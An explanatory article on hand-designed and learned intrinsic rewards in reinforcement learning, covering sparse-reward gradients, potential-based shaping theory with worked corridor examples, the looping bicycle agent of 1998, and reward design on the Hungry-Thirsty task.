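# Hand-designed and learned intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning

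## Task rewards, shaping rewards and intrinsic rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward defines the task. It might be points in a video game, the distance a robot walks, or, in a maze, one for reaching the exit and zero for everything else. Rewards like the one in the maze are common and hard to learn from, so since the 1990s researchers have added a second reward solely to help the agent learn. People can write this second reward using what they know about the task, or leave some or all of it to an algorithm. These approaches differ in how much human knowledge and training they need and how reliably they work.

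### How an agent learns from reward

Training repeats a loop in which the agent receives a description of the current state $s_t$ at time step $t$, picks an action $a_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and the next state. Each pass through this loop is an environment step, and researchers usually measure the amount of training by the number of these steps. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as one game or one attempt at a maze, after which the environment resets. The agent picks actions using its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$.

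The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 0.37. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ onward under policy $\pi$. Returns satisfy $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, so an agent can estimate the value of one state from the estimated value of the next, without waiting for the episode to end.

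Policy-gradient methods adjust $\theta$ directly, in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, give the basic formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The agent plays some episodes and then, for every action it took, shifts its weights in that direction by an amount proportional to the return that followed, so actions that came before high returns become more frequent. Practical algorithms such as A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also train a second network, the critic, to estimate $V(s)$. They scale each update by how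 far the outcome exceeded the critic's estimate, which makes learning less noisy.

### Why a sparse reward teaches so little

The policy-gradient formula multiplies every term by the return, so an episode without reward produces no update. For example, suppose an agent must pass through a corridor with ten doors, each with four buttons. One button opens the door, and the other three end the episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 for passing the tenth door and 0 for anything else. An untrained agent that presses buttons at random gets through with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, about one in a million. In almost every episode, all the returns are zero and the policy does not change.

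If the agent receives an extra 0.1 for each door, a quarter of its episodes bring some reward on the first press, so it soon learns the first button, then the second. The bonus turns a sparse reward, meaning one that is zero almost everywhere, into a dense one.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) proves a similar result for a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient on a long chain is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$, even though the policy is far from the best one. This bound applies to the exact gradient, so the gradient would be tiny even without sampling error. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that the gradient goes to zero for any stochastic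 policy as rewards become sparser.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that systematically explore small state spaces solve the chain in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length. A plain policy-gradient agent has no incentive to visit new states, but an extra reward can provide one.

### The additive form

Most methods add the extra reward to the task reward at every step:

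$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot r_{\text{extra}}$$

The agent trains on $r_{\text{total}}$ but is judged only on $r_{\text{task}}$. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes the same distinction in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of extra rewards that change during training. In the corridor, $r_{\text{extra}}$ is 1 per door and $\lambda$ is 0.1. An agent that opens nine doors in every episode and then presses a wrong button gets a total reward of 0.9 per episode, but its task score is zero.

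If the weight $\lambda$ is too small, the extra reward has no effect, and if it is too large, the agent pursues the extra reward for its own sake. Cho and Tran warn that an agent may fail to notice that it has completed the task when badly scaled or shifting extra rewards overshadow the task reward. Some researchers prefer a weighted average, $\lambda r_{\text{extra}} + (1-\lambda) r_{\text{task}}$, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives as a common form. They still have to choose $\lambda$ and face the same trade-off.

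An arbitrary extra reward can also change which policy is best. The classical way to avoid this is potential-based shaping, which assigns a number to each state and uses discounted differences between these numbers as the extra reward.

### Three sources of the extra reward

The oldest source is a formula that people write for one task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving and judged that 13 included reward terms based on rules of thumb about good driving. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for passing other vehicles, and one penalised changing lanes. Such terms let the agent benefit from the designer's knowledge, but each can be wrong in situations the designer overlooked. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car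 from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

A second source is a general formula that in principle works for any task. The best-known examples are exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching something new. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) divides them into bonuses for rarely visited states and bonuses for states whose outcomes the agent predicts badly. The designer of such a formula does not need to know where the exit of the maze is. The size of the bonus depends on the agent's own experience, and it usually shrinks as visits accumulate and predictions improve.

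The third source is a function whose parameters an algorithm trains to increase the task return. Zheng and colleagues gave their agent a policy and a separate reward network with parameters $\eta$. The policy learns from the sum of the task reward and the network's reward, while the network learns from the task reward alone. People don't specify which states or actions are promising, but they still supply the task reward, the inputs and structure of the reward network, and $\lambda$.

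Researchers disagree about which of these rewards to call "intrinsic". Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) write in *BAMDP Shaping* that researchers usually call extra rewards intrinsic motivation if they apply across many domains, and reward shaping if they are specific to a task. Lidayan and colleagues call both "pseudo-rewards" and analyse them in one framework. Yu and colleagues describe intrinsic rewards as often independent of any particular task objective. That description suits novelty bonuses well but is a poor fit for the reward network of Zheng and colleagues, which they call intrinsic even though it learns only from the task objective. The broadest definition is the most practical for comparing methods. Under it, an intrinsic reward is any extra reward that guides the agent's learning but is not used to judge its performance. A shaping reward is added to speed up learning, usually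 using knowledge of the task, so the two terms overlap.

Researchers disagree about how to classify exploration bonuses. Zheng and colleagues class them as "expert-designed and not learned", and Yu and colleagues also list their source as human. Bahrpeyma counts them as a form of shaping that adapts during training, because visit counts and prediction networks change with experience, but concedes that this follows from the review's own broad definition and that readers with a narrower one may disagree.

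Exploration bonuses are both hand-designed and learned, since people choose the formula and the agent's experience determines the values. When a novelty bonus draws the agent away from its task, the bonus keeps rewarding novelty, and a person usually has to lower $\lambda$ or change the formula. If a trained reward does the same, training adjusts $\eta$ in response to the falling task return. It therefore makes sense to treat exploration bonuses as a separate group.

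Language models make rewards even harder to classify, because they can write a reward formula or judge an agent's behaviour in place of a person. Yu and colleagues treat AI as a separate source of rewards.

### Choosing a reward as a bilevel problem

Training a reward to raise the task return means solving two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning: given a reward, find a good policy. The outer problem is to choose the reward so that the policy which comes out of the inner problem does well on the task. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, and *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) lists reward learning among its applications. In symbols:

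$$\max_{\eta}\; J_{\text{task}}\big(\theta^*(\eta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\eta) = \arg\max_{\theta}\; J_{\text{total}}(\theta;\, \eta)$$

Here $J_{\text{total}}(\theta; \eta)$ is the expected return when the agent trains on $r_{\text{total}}$ with reward parameters $\eta$, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected return in task reward alone. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a validation score as the outer score, instead of training performance, to find rewards whose policies carry over to new environments.

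If the inner problem always produced the best policy, an extra reward of zero would solve the equation as well as any other. Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that ignoring the extra terms can be one of several optimal solutions, and they suggest steering the outer search toward denser rewards. Extra rewards are useful because real agents have limited data, memory and computation. Zheng and colleagues base their approach on the idea that the best reward for training such agents can differ from the reward that defines the task.

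The outer problem takes a lot of computation, because scoring one value of $\eta$ exactly requires training a policy on it from start to finish. Faster methods change the reward after every small policy update, using a meta-gradient, the derivative of task performance taken through that update. The outer problem also requires some task reward. In the ten-door corridor, if no policy ever reaches the last door, every value of $\eta$ scores zero and the algorithm cannot rank them. A trained reward can therefore make better use of a weak task reward, but it cannot by itself make up for a task reward that no policy ever receives.

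People who write rewards by hand solve the same outer problem informally. They draft a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward and train again. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. They asked researchers behind eight driving publications how they had designed their rewards, and all eight accounts described some version of this process. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites earlier work in which tuning as few as four reward weights proved surprisingly difficult, even in small tasks with a finite table of states.

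### Four questions for comparing methods

Four questions make it possible to compare methods as different as a hand-written bonus for a simulated bicycle and a trained reward network for Atari games:

1. What knowledge did people supply? This includes the formula, but also the inputs to a reward network, the choice of training tasks and the value of $\lambda$.
2. How many environment steps did the method use in total, including the steps that went into searching and tuning?
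3. How much did the results vary between runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, and between tasks?
4. How did the method fail? The agent may learn nothing, or it may engage in reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the written reward without doing what the designer intended. A less visible failure, which Knox and colleagues describe, is an extra reward that speeds up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach.

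The second question is the easiest to answer misleadingly. If a designer trains agents on 20 drafts of a reward for 5 million steps each and publishes the best one, the published learning curve ends at 5 million steps, but the project used 100 million. Someone with a new task can't simply copy the finished reward, so they should expect to need closer to 100 million steps. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping rewards because they consider shaping part of the solution, which leaves the problem unchanged. By the same reasoning, the steps used to find the shaping reward should be included in the total training needed for the solution.

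Algorithms that learn a reward also require tuning that their learning curves don't show. For their Atari experiments, Zheng and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ and four values of another weight, and plotted the best results. Running each of the 24 combinations once would take 1.2 billion steps per game, while the learning curve shows a run of 50 million. The baseline agent used standard settings and had no comparable search. Bahrpeyma asks researchers to give competing methods similar tuning budgets, since otherwise a better score may only reflect a longer search.

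Tuning a reward can also distort comparisons between learning algorithms. Knox and colleagues argue that a reward people tuned while watching one algorithm tends to favour that algorithm, and may work less well with another or over a longer training run.

The total number of steps used to develop a reward is often impossible to reconstruct. Of the ten driving publications that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time-step length. They got the details of the other nine by corresponding with their authors. When a publication leaves out rejected drafts of its reward, the steps it reports are only a lower bound on the total.

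## The simulated bicycle and the theory of safe shaping

The term "reward shaping" comes from behavioural psychology, where shaping means training an animal by rewarding small steps towards the desired behaviour. In an example from Brown University lecture slides (2024), a trainer teaches a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) applied the same idea to a simulated bicycle in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. One of their early rewards failed, and according to Bahrpeyma, that failure prompted the theorem that still defines safe shaping.

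### The bicycle that rode in circles

The agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a target 1,000 metres from the start by turning the handlebars and shifting the rider's weight. Randløv and Alstrøm point out that it had to solve balancing and getting to a particular place at the same time. A reward for arrival alone would be extremely sparse, because an untrained rider falls long before reaching the target.

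Randløv and Alstrøm had one neural network learn to balance and another learn to steer. They trained the agent with Sarsa(λ), which estimates the return from each action and, after every reward, also corrects its estimates for the actions taken shortly before. They added a reward for progress to help with the steering.

In their first experiments, the agent earned this reward for riding towards the target but was not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that approached the target and losing none on the other half. A steady circle is also an easy path for a bicycle to hold, so circling helped the agent balance too.

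After changing the reward, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance and then ride to the target. How much shaping the task requires depends on the learning algorithm. About twenty years later, Le and Chung used newer algorithms to train a single agent to reach the target without shaping.

### The same failure in a corridor

A corridor with five states, numbered 0 to 4, is small enough to show exactly why the bicycle agent circled. In the corridor, an agent starts in state 2 and moves one state left or right at each step. Entering state 4 gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

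Without shaping, the best policy is to walk right twice. The reward arrives on the second step, so the return is 0.9. Now suppose a designer adds 1 for every step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. Walking to the goal is then worth

$$1 + 0.9 \times (1 + 1) = 2.8$$

The agent can also go back and forth between states 2 and 3 forever. Every second step goes right and pays 1, which is worth

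$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

An agent that maximises the total reward will therefore never finish. More training will only make it follow the loop more consistently, because the fault is in the reward.

An obvious fix is to subtract 1 for every step to the left. The loop is then worth $1 - 0.9 + 0.81 - \dots \approx 0.53$, and walking to the goal is best again. The loop still has a positive value because each gain comes one step before the matching loss and is discounted less. This remainder is harmless in this corridor but might not be in another task.

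### Shaping with a potential function

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that removes the remainder altogether. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state. This number is the state's potential, and it should be higher in more promising states. For moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

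The theorem states that adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chose. The proof adds up the shaping rewards along one episode, discounted in the usual way. The first three terms are

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big]$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ that the agent gains on arriving in $s_1$ cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ it pays on leaving. The same happens at $s_2$ and at every later state, so the sum collapses like a folding telescope:

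$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term vanishes if the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero. It also vanishes if the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument holds for each sequence of states, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random.

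The same reasoning applies to single actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes this to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, shaping doesn't change which action is best.

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal, which is −2 for state 2, −1 for state 3 and 0 for the goal. The shaping reward is then $0.9 \times (-1) + 2 = 1.1$ for stepping from 2 to 3, −0.8 for stepping back, and 1 for stepping from 3 into the goal. The returns below, all from state 2, show the effect of each reward.

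| Extra reward | Walking to the goal | Going back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| +1 for each step right | 2.80 | 5.26 |
| +1 for each step right, −1 for each step left | 2.80 | 0.53 |
| Potential: minus the steps left to the goal | 2.90 | 2.00 |

With the potential, shaping raises both returns by exactly $-\Phi(2) = 2$. The loop still collects positive shaping reward, and Bahrpeyma warns against the common belief that loops earn no shaping reward under a potential. The theorem guarantees that looping earns no more shaping reward than any other policy from the same start.

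It is easy to overlook the condition that final states must have zero potential. Suppose state 0 is also an exit, with no task reward, and the designer leaves its potential at 5. Walking two steps left then earns an extra $0.81 \times 5 = 4.05$, while walking right earns a task return of 0.9, so the agent takes the wrong exit. Grześ showed in 2017 that violating the condition changes the solution the learner converges to. When an algorithm learns the potential, the programmer has to set it to zero explicitly at final states.

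Ng and colleagues traced several known shaping failures to rewards that lacked the potential form. They also described how to build potentials from the distance to a goal and from subgoals. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the mathematical result to earlier work by Porteus, who published it in 1975 as a "transformation method".

### In what sense the form is necessary

The theorem also has a converse. According to Ng and colleagues, for any additive shaping reward without the potential form, there is some environment in which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. The designer's own environment may not be one of these, but the designer can't be sure without knowing more about the task.

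The corridor with +1 for right and −1 for left illustrates this. No potential can produce these rewards. The step from 3 into the goal would require $\Phi(3) = -1$, the step from 2 to 3 would then require $\Phi(2) = -1.9$, and stepping back from 3 to 2 would give −0.71 instead of −1. Walking to the goal is still the best policy, but only because the shaping happens to reward steps toward it. If the goal moves to state 0 while the shaping stays the same, walking to it is worth −1, whereas walking to the right end and staying there is worth 1.9.

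*Reward Shaping* notes that the original converse assumes "complete" transition dynamics, and that a similar converse holds under weaker assumptions. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead considered a single task and characterised all the reward changes that preserve its optimal policies.

Exploration bonuses rarely have the potential form, so researchers have used this freedom to make them safe. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues, Generalized Reward Matching, that adds a bonus to the agent's reward and then subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, by the end of the episode. The amount subtracted may depend on everything that has happened so far but not on later actions. The bonus can therefore encourage exploration during the episode without giving the agent a net gain from collecting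 bonuses. A later method by Forbes and colleagues also works for tasks without episodes. It uses the agent's own value estimates to correct any bonus that would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

### A potential is a first guess at the values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what a potential does to a learner. Consider Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. After each step, it computes an error, the difference between what the step suggests the estimate should be and what it currently is, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of that error. With potential-based shaping, the error is

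$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state gives

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

This is the error of an agent without shaping whose table holds $Q + \Phi$. If one agent starts with zeros and receives the shaping reward, and another starts with $\Phi(s)$ in every entry and receives only the task reward, the same experience produces the same corrections in both, so their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. If both choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as most simple agents do, they also behave identically.

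Under these conditions, a designer can enter the potential into the table before training and leave the reward unchanged. The equivalence also shows that a potential is a guess at how much return each state offers. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof covers tables and related simple learners. It does not automatically extend to neural networks, where correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others.

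### Potentials that change during training

A fixed potential can only express what the designer knew at the start. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, argued that fixed shaping cannot express some prior knowledge. In a simulated walking task, they compared a fixed shaping function and no shaping with "dynamic shaping", in which the specific function emerged from the agent's early experience.

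Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential may change at every step without affecting the optimal policies. The agent must use the potential that is current when it leaves a state and the one that is current when it arrives in the next:

$$F_t = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The terms still cancel, because the agent gains $\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$ when it enters a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. The sum is again $-\Phi_0(s_0)$ plus a final term that vanishes under the usual conditions. If the programmer instead uses the newest potential for both terms, each visited state leaves a remainder of $\gamma^t\big(\Phi_t(s_t) - \Phi_{t+1}(s_t)\big)$. The agent can then gain reward by being in a state when that state's potential falls.

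The result allows a potential to come from almost anywhere. Adamczyk and colleagues, for example, use the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential. According to Bahrpeyma, if the potential depends only on time, or on a summary of experience that evolves in a regular way, the guarantee applies once that information is counted as part of the state. But if the potential depends on the network's weights, the guarantee applies to the combined system of learner and environment, and the optimal policies of the original task may change.

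In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning arbitrary advice into a potential by training an extra value function on it, and claimed that this would leave the optimal policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues later showed, by proof and by experiment, that the method can change the optimal policy. Their replacement leaves the reward unchanged and instead lets the advice influence which actions the agent chooses, with an effect that fades over time.

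Lidayan and colleagues obtained a weaker result for potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If such a potential is bounded and only rises during training, its increases must eventually become tiny. The shaped policy therefore eventually stays within any chosen margin of optimal on the real task. The result does not bound how long this takes.

### When shaping speeds up learning

These theorems concern only safety, and a safe potential can still be useless or even harmful. If $\Phi$ is the same in every state of the corridor except the goal, it gives the agent no information about which way to go. If a designer gets the sign wrong and uses plus the number of steps left, each step toward the goal from 2 to 3 gives a reward of −1.1, and each step away from it from 2 to 1 gives +0.7. Walking to the goal is still the best policy, with a return of −1.1 against −2 for never arriving,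 but an untrained agent will spend a long time at the wrong end of the corridor before it learns this.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function $V^*$, the return from each state under the best policy. In the corridor this is 0.9 for state 2, 1 for state 3 and 0 for the goal, where no reward remains. The step from 2 to 3 then gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$. The step into the goal also gives 0 in total, because the shaping reward of −1 cancels the task reward. Turning back from 3 to 2 gives −0.19. Every correct step gives zero and every mistake gives an immediate negative reward, so the agent can learn the right action by looking only one step ahead. However, knowing $V^*$ already amounts to solving the task.

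Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked how much a rough approximation of $V^*$ helps. Practitioners mostly write shaping rewards by hand, even though theorists recommend exploration bonuses. The paper's explanation is that even the best general exploration method must visit every state at least once in the worst case, and many tasks have too many states for that.

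They assume that the designer supplies a guess $\tilde V(s)$ for every state, and that some number $\beta \geq 1$ exists for which

$$V^*(s) \leq \beta \tilde V(s) \quad \text{for all } s$$

The guess may be too low, but never by more than a factor of $\beta$. A guess with $\beta = 2$ rules out much more than one with $\beta = 100$. The designer does not need to know $\beta$, because the algorithm can find a suitable value while it runs.

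Gupta and colleagues put this guess into UCBVI, an exploration algorithm for tasks with a finite table of states. UCBVI counts how often each action has led from each state to each other state. It then computes optimistic values by adding a bonus to actions it has tried only a few times, and picks the action with the highest value. An action with poor results loses its bonus as the counts grow, and the agent switches to another.

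The shaped version scales each bonus by $\beta\tilde V$ instead of by $H$, the number of steps in an episode, and caps the optimistic value of each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. The original uses $H$ because every remaining step could give the maximum reward of 1. In a task with 100 steps and a single reward of 1 at the goal, this overestimates the largest possible return by a factor of 100. With smaller bonuses, the agent stops trying poor actions sooner.

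The cap lets the agent skip whole regions. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a maze, the goal, worth 1, lies to the right, the guess for the first room on the left is 0.1, and $\beta$ is 2. That room, and everything the agent can reach through it, can then be worth at most 0.2. Once the agent has tried the left door often enough to be sure where it leads, it has no reason to use it again and never has to explore the rooms behind it. If $\beta$ were 10, the cap would be 1, and the agent could not rule out the left half.

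The main theorem measures regret, the total return an agent loses over $T$ episodes compared with an optimal policy. In simplified form, it gives the bound

$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\Big(B \log(T/\delta) + \text{Regret}_{\text{UCBVI}}(S_{\text{remain}}, T)\Big)$$

Here $S_{\text{remain}}$ is the set of states that the guess does not rule out, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $B$ depends on the task and the quality of the guess but not on $T$. The part of the bound that comes from ruling out bad regions grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The $\sqrt{T}$ part grows faster but depends only on the states that remain. In the maze, the guess roughly halves that set, and in a larger task it could shrink it by orders of magnitude.

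The whole argument depends on this assumption. If the guess is far too low for a room on the way to the goal, the cap can rule out the best route, and the agent may never discover the mistake. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk because a bad potential doesn't change which policy is optimal. The theorem also covers only one algorithm, which uses the guess in its bonuses and caps and never adds it to the reward. It explains why good shaping can save so much exploration, but it doesn't quantify the savings for a neural network trained on a shaping reward.

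Laud and DeJong proposed in 2003 that shaping speeds up learning in a different way, by shortening the "reward horizon", the number of decisions the agent must make after an action before it receives an informative reward. With a short horizon, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task instead of the whole task. The corridor with $\Phi = V^*$ is the extreme case, with a horizon of one step.

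### Where the guarantee weakens

The theorem describes a decision problem without including the learning algorithm. Bahrpeyma examined how shaping interacts with the components of current systems and found several places where a program can break the theorem's conditions unnoticed.

Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the agent learns repeatedly. If the potential has changed since the agent took a step, the stored shaping reward is out of date. Suppose the corridor agent stored its steps when states 2 and 3 had potentials of −2 and −1. The potentials have since risen to 1 and 2, and the program updates the arrival term of each stored reward but not the departure term. Stepping from 2 to 3 now gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 2 + 2 = 3.8$, and stepping back gives $0.9 \times 1 + 1 = 1.9$. Repeating this loop has a return of 29, against 5.6 for walking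 to the goal, so the agent is again rewarded more for looping, as the bicycle was for riding in circles.

Recomputing both terms with the current potential avoids this, because the result is an ordinary potential-based reward. But the potential keeps changing, so the agent works on a series of slightly different problems. Storing the original rewards keeps the record accurate but mixes steps from many versions of the potential, so the learning problem again keeps changing. Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at intervals and emptying the buffer each time, which discards data. The review found no controlled study that compares these options.

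The distinction matters for a method that Müller and Kudenko proposed in 2026. It learns a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model, which can judge images, and recomputes the stored rewards whenever the potential changes. They appeal to the theorem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma could not tell from their description which terms they recompute, and argues that in either case the theorem would not cover the method without further justification.

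If the potential comes from a learned critic's value estimates, the critic trains on a reward that depends on its own output. Researchers have analysed this feedback loop for values stored in a table, but the standard theorems do not cover it when a neural network learns from its own estimates and from old data.

Reward normalisation, which rescales rewards during training to keep them in a convenient range, can change the balance between task reward and shaping reward. It can also stop the gain for arriving at a state from cancelling the loss for leaving it, because the program may divide the two by different numbers if its estimate of the typical reward changes in between. Bahrpeyma advises monitoring task and shaping rewards separately.

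Even a fixed and correctly programmed potential can behave differently in practice than in theory. Adding 10 to the potential of every state in the corridor except the goal preserves the best policy, but the step into the goal now gives a total reward of −8, while turning back from state 3 gives only −1.8. The agent has to learn to accept the large penalty because avoiding it leads to a long series of smaller ones. In 2025 Müller and Kudenko found that such shifts measurably affect how well potential-based shaping works with neural networks. The designer therefore has to tune the level and scale of a potential, which takes additional training runs.

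### Bicycle rewards in 2026

Gupta and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping in its pure form, and two recent bicycle robots fit this pattern. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that performs stunts. Its reward for following a path is the change in distance to a target point at each step, so moving away subtracts what moving closer added, which avoids the mistake of 1998. This reward is the potential-based form with $\gamma$ set to 1, and with any lower discount factor it leaves a remainder like the 0.53 in the corridor.

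That reward is one of many terms. The others include rewards for matching set orientations and penalties for leaning sideways, riding faster than 2.5 metres per second and steering abruptly. The weights range from 200 for following the path to one ten-millionth for mechanical power. People had to choose all of them, and the theorem doesn't help with most, because the penalties are meant to change which behaviour is best.

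*CycleRL* (2026) trains a bicycle controller in simulation for use on a real bicycle. The agent earns a constant reward for every step it stays upright, plus rewards for matching a given speed and heading. The designers gave speed and heading more weight than staying upright, to keep the agent from settling on a "stand-still" policy. The corridor has the same problem if the agent earns a constant 0.2 per step, because never finishing is then worth 2.0 and walking to the goal is worth 1.28. When designers can't guarantee that a reward term is harmless, they have to watch the agent and adjust the weights, or let an algorithm learn them.

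### Knowledge, steps, variation and failures

In the 1998 bicycle experiment, people divided the task into balancing and steering and chose to reward movement toward the target. A potential function requires more from its designer, who must assign a number to every state. It works best when those numbers are close to the optimal values the agent is trying to learn.

The environment steps for the bicycle include those from the runs in which it rode in circles. Basing the shaping reward on a potential removes the need for runs to discover profitable loops, but tuning the potential's scale still takes runs.

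The theorem establishes that potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, but it does not limit variation between runs. Two agents with the same potential and different random seeds can take very different amounts of time to find an optimal policy, or fail to find one.

The bicycle agent hacked its reward by collecting progress reward without making progress. A correctly implemented potential prevents this, but it still allows a failure that is harder to notice, in which the agent follows poor guidance and learns slowly or not at all.

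## Experts and exhaustive search on the Hungry-Thirsty task

A potential function lets designers guide an agent without changing the best policy, but they still have to decide what the guidance should be. Researchers have studied two ways of making this decision on the Hungry-Thirsty task, a small grid puzzle. They have tested thousands of rewards by computer, and they have watched experts write rewards by hand.

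### The task

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) placed an agent in a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, both chosen at random and fixed for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it removes hunger for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 at each later step.

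The task score is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry. Drinking earns nothing directly, but an agent that never drinks soon cannot eat. Booth, Knox and colleagues later gave the task to human designers in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They report that the food is 5 steps from the water in the easiest layout and 16 in the hardest. Over 16 steps, the agent has only a $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$ chance of reaching the food before its thirst returns.

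### The best reward for a particular agent

Singh and colleagues used the task to illustrate their optimal reward framework, which defines a good reward by how well an agent does when it learns from it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, write the definition as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

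Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm and settings, and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidate rewards. $P$ is the distribution of environments, such as the possible layouts of food and water. The history $h$ records everything that happens while the agent learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$, and $F(h)$ is the task score for that history. The agent learns from the candidate reward instead of the task reward, though any candidate reward can be written as the task reward plus an extra reward.

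Finding the optimal reward is a bilevel problem. For each candidate reward, the inner problem produces the agent's behavior over its lifetime, including its early mistakes, rather than the best policy for that reward. A reward that speeds up learning therefore scores higher. If the task reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward cannot do worse than the task reward.

Singh and colleagues (2010) also explain why potential-based shaping is not always enough. Shaping preserves the best policy, but this is of limited use to an agent that cannot reach that policy. In one experiment, a worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and a new one appeared in another corridor whenever the agent ate. The agent could not see the worm from a distance, and its learned model of the world wrongly predicted food where it had found food before. Rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms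 in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. Adding a reward for actions it had not taken recently raised the average to 408.7. The agent rewarded only for eating was already following the best plan under its faulty model, so Singh and colleagues argue that it needed a reward that permanently changed its behaviour.

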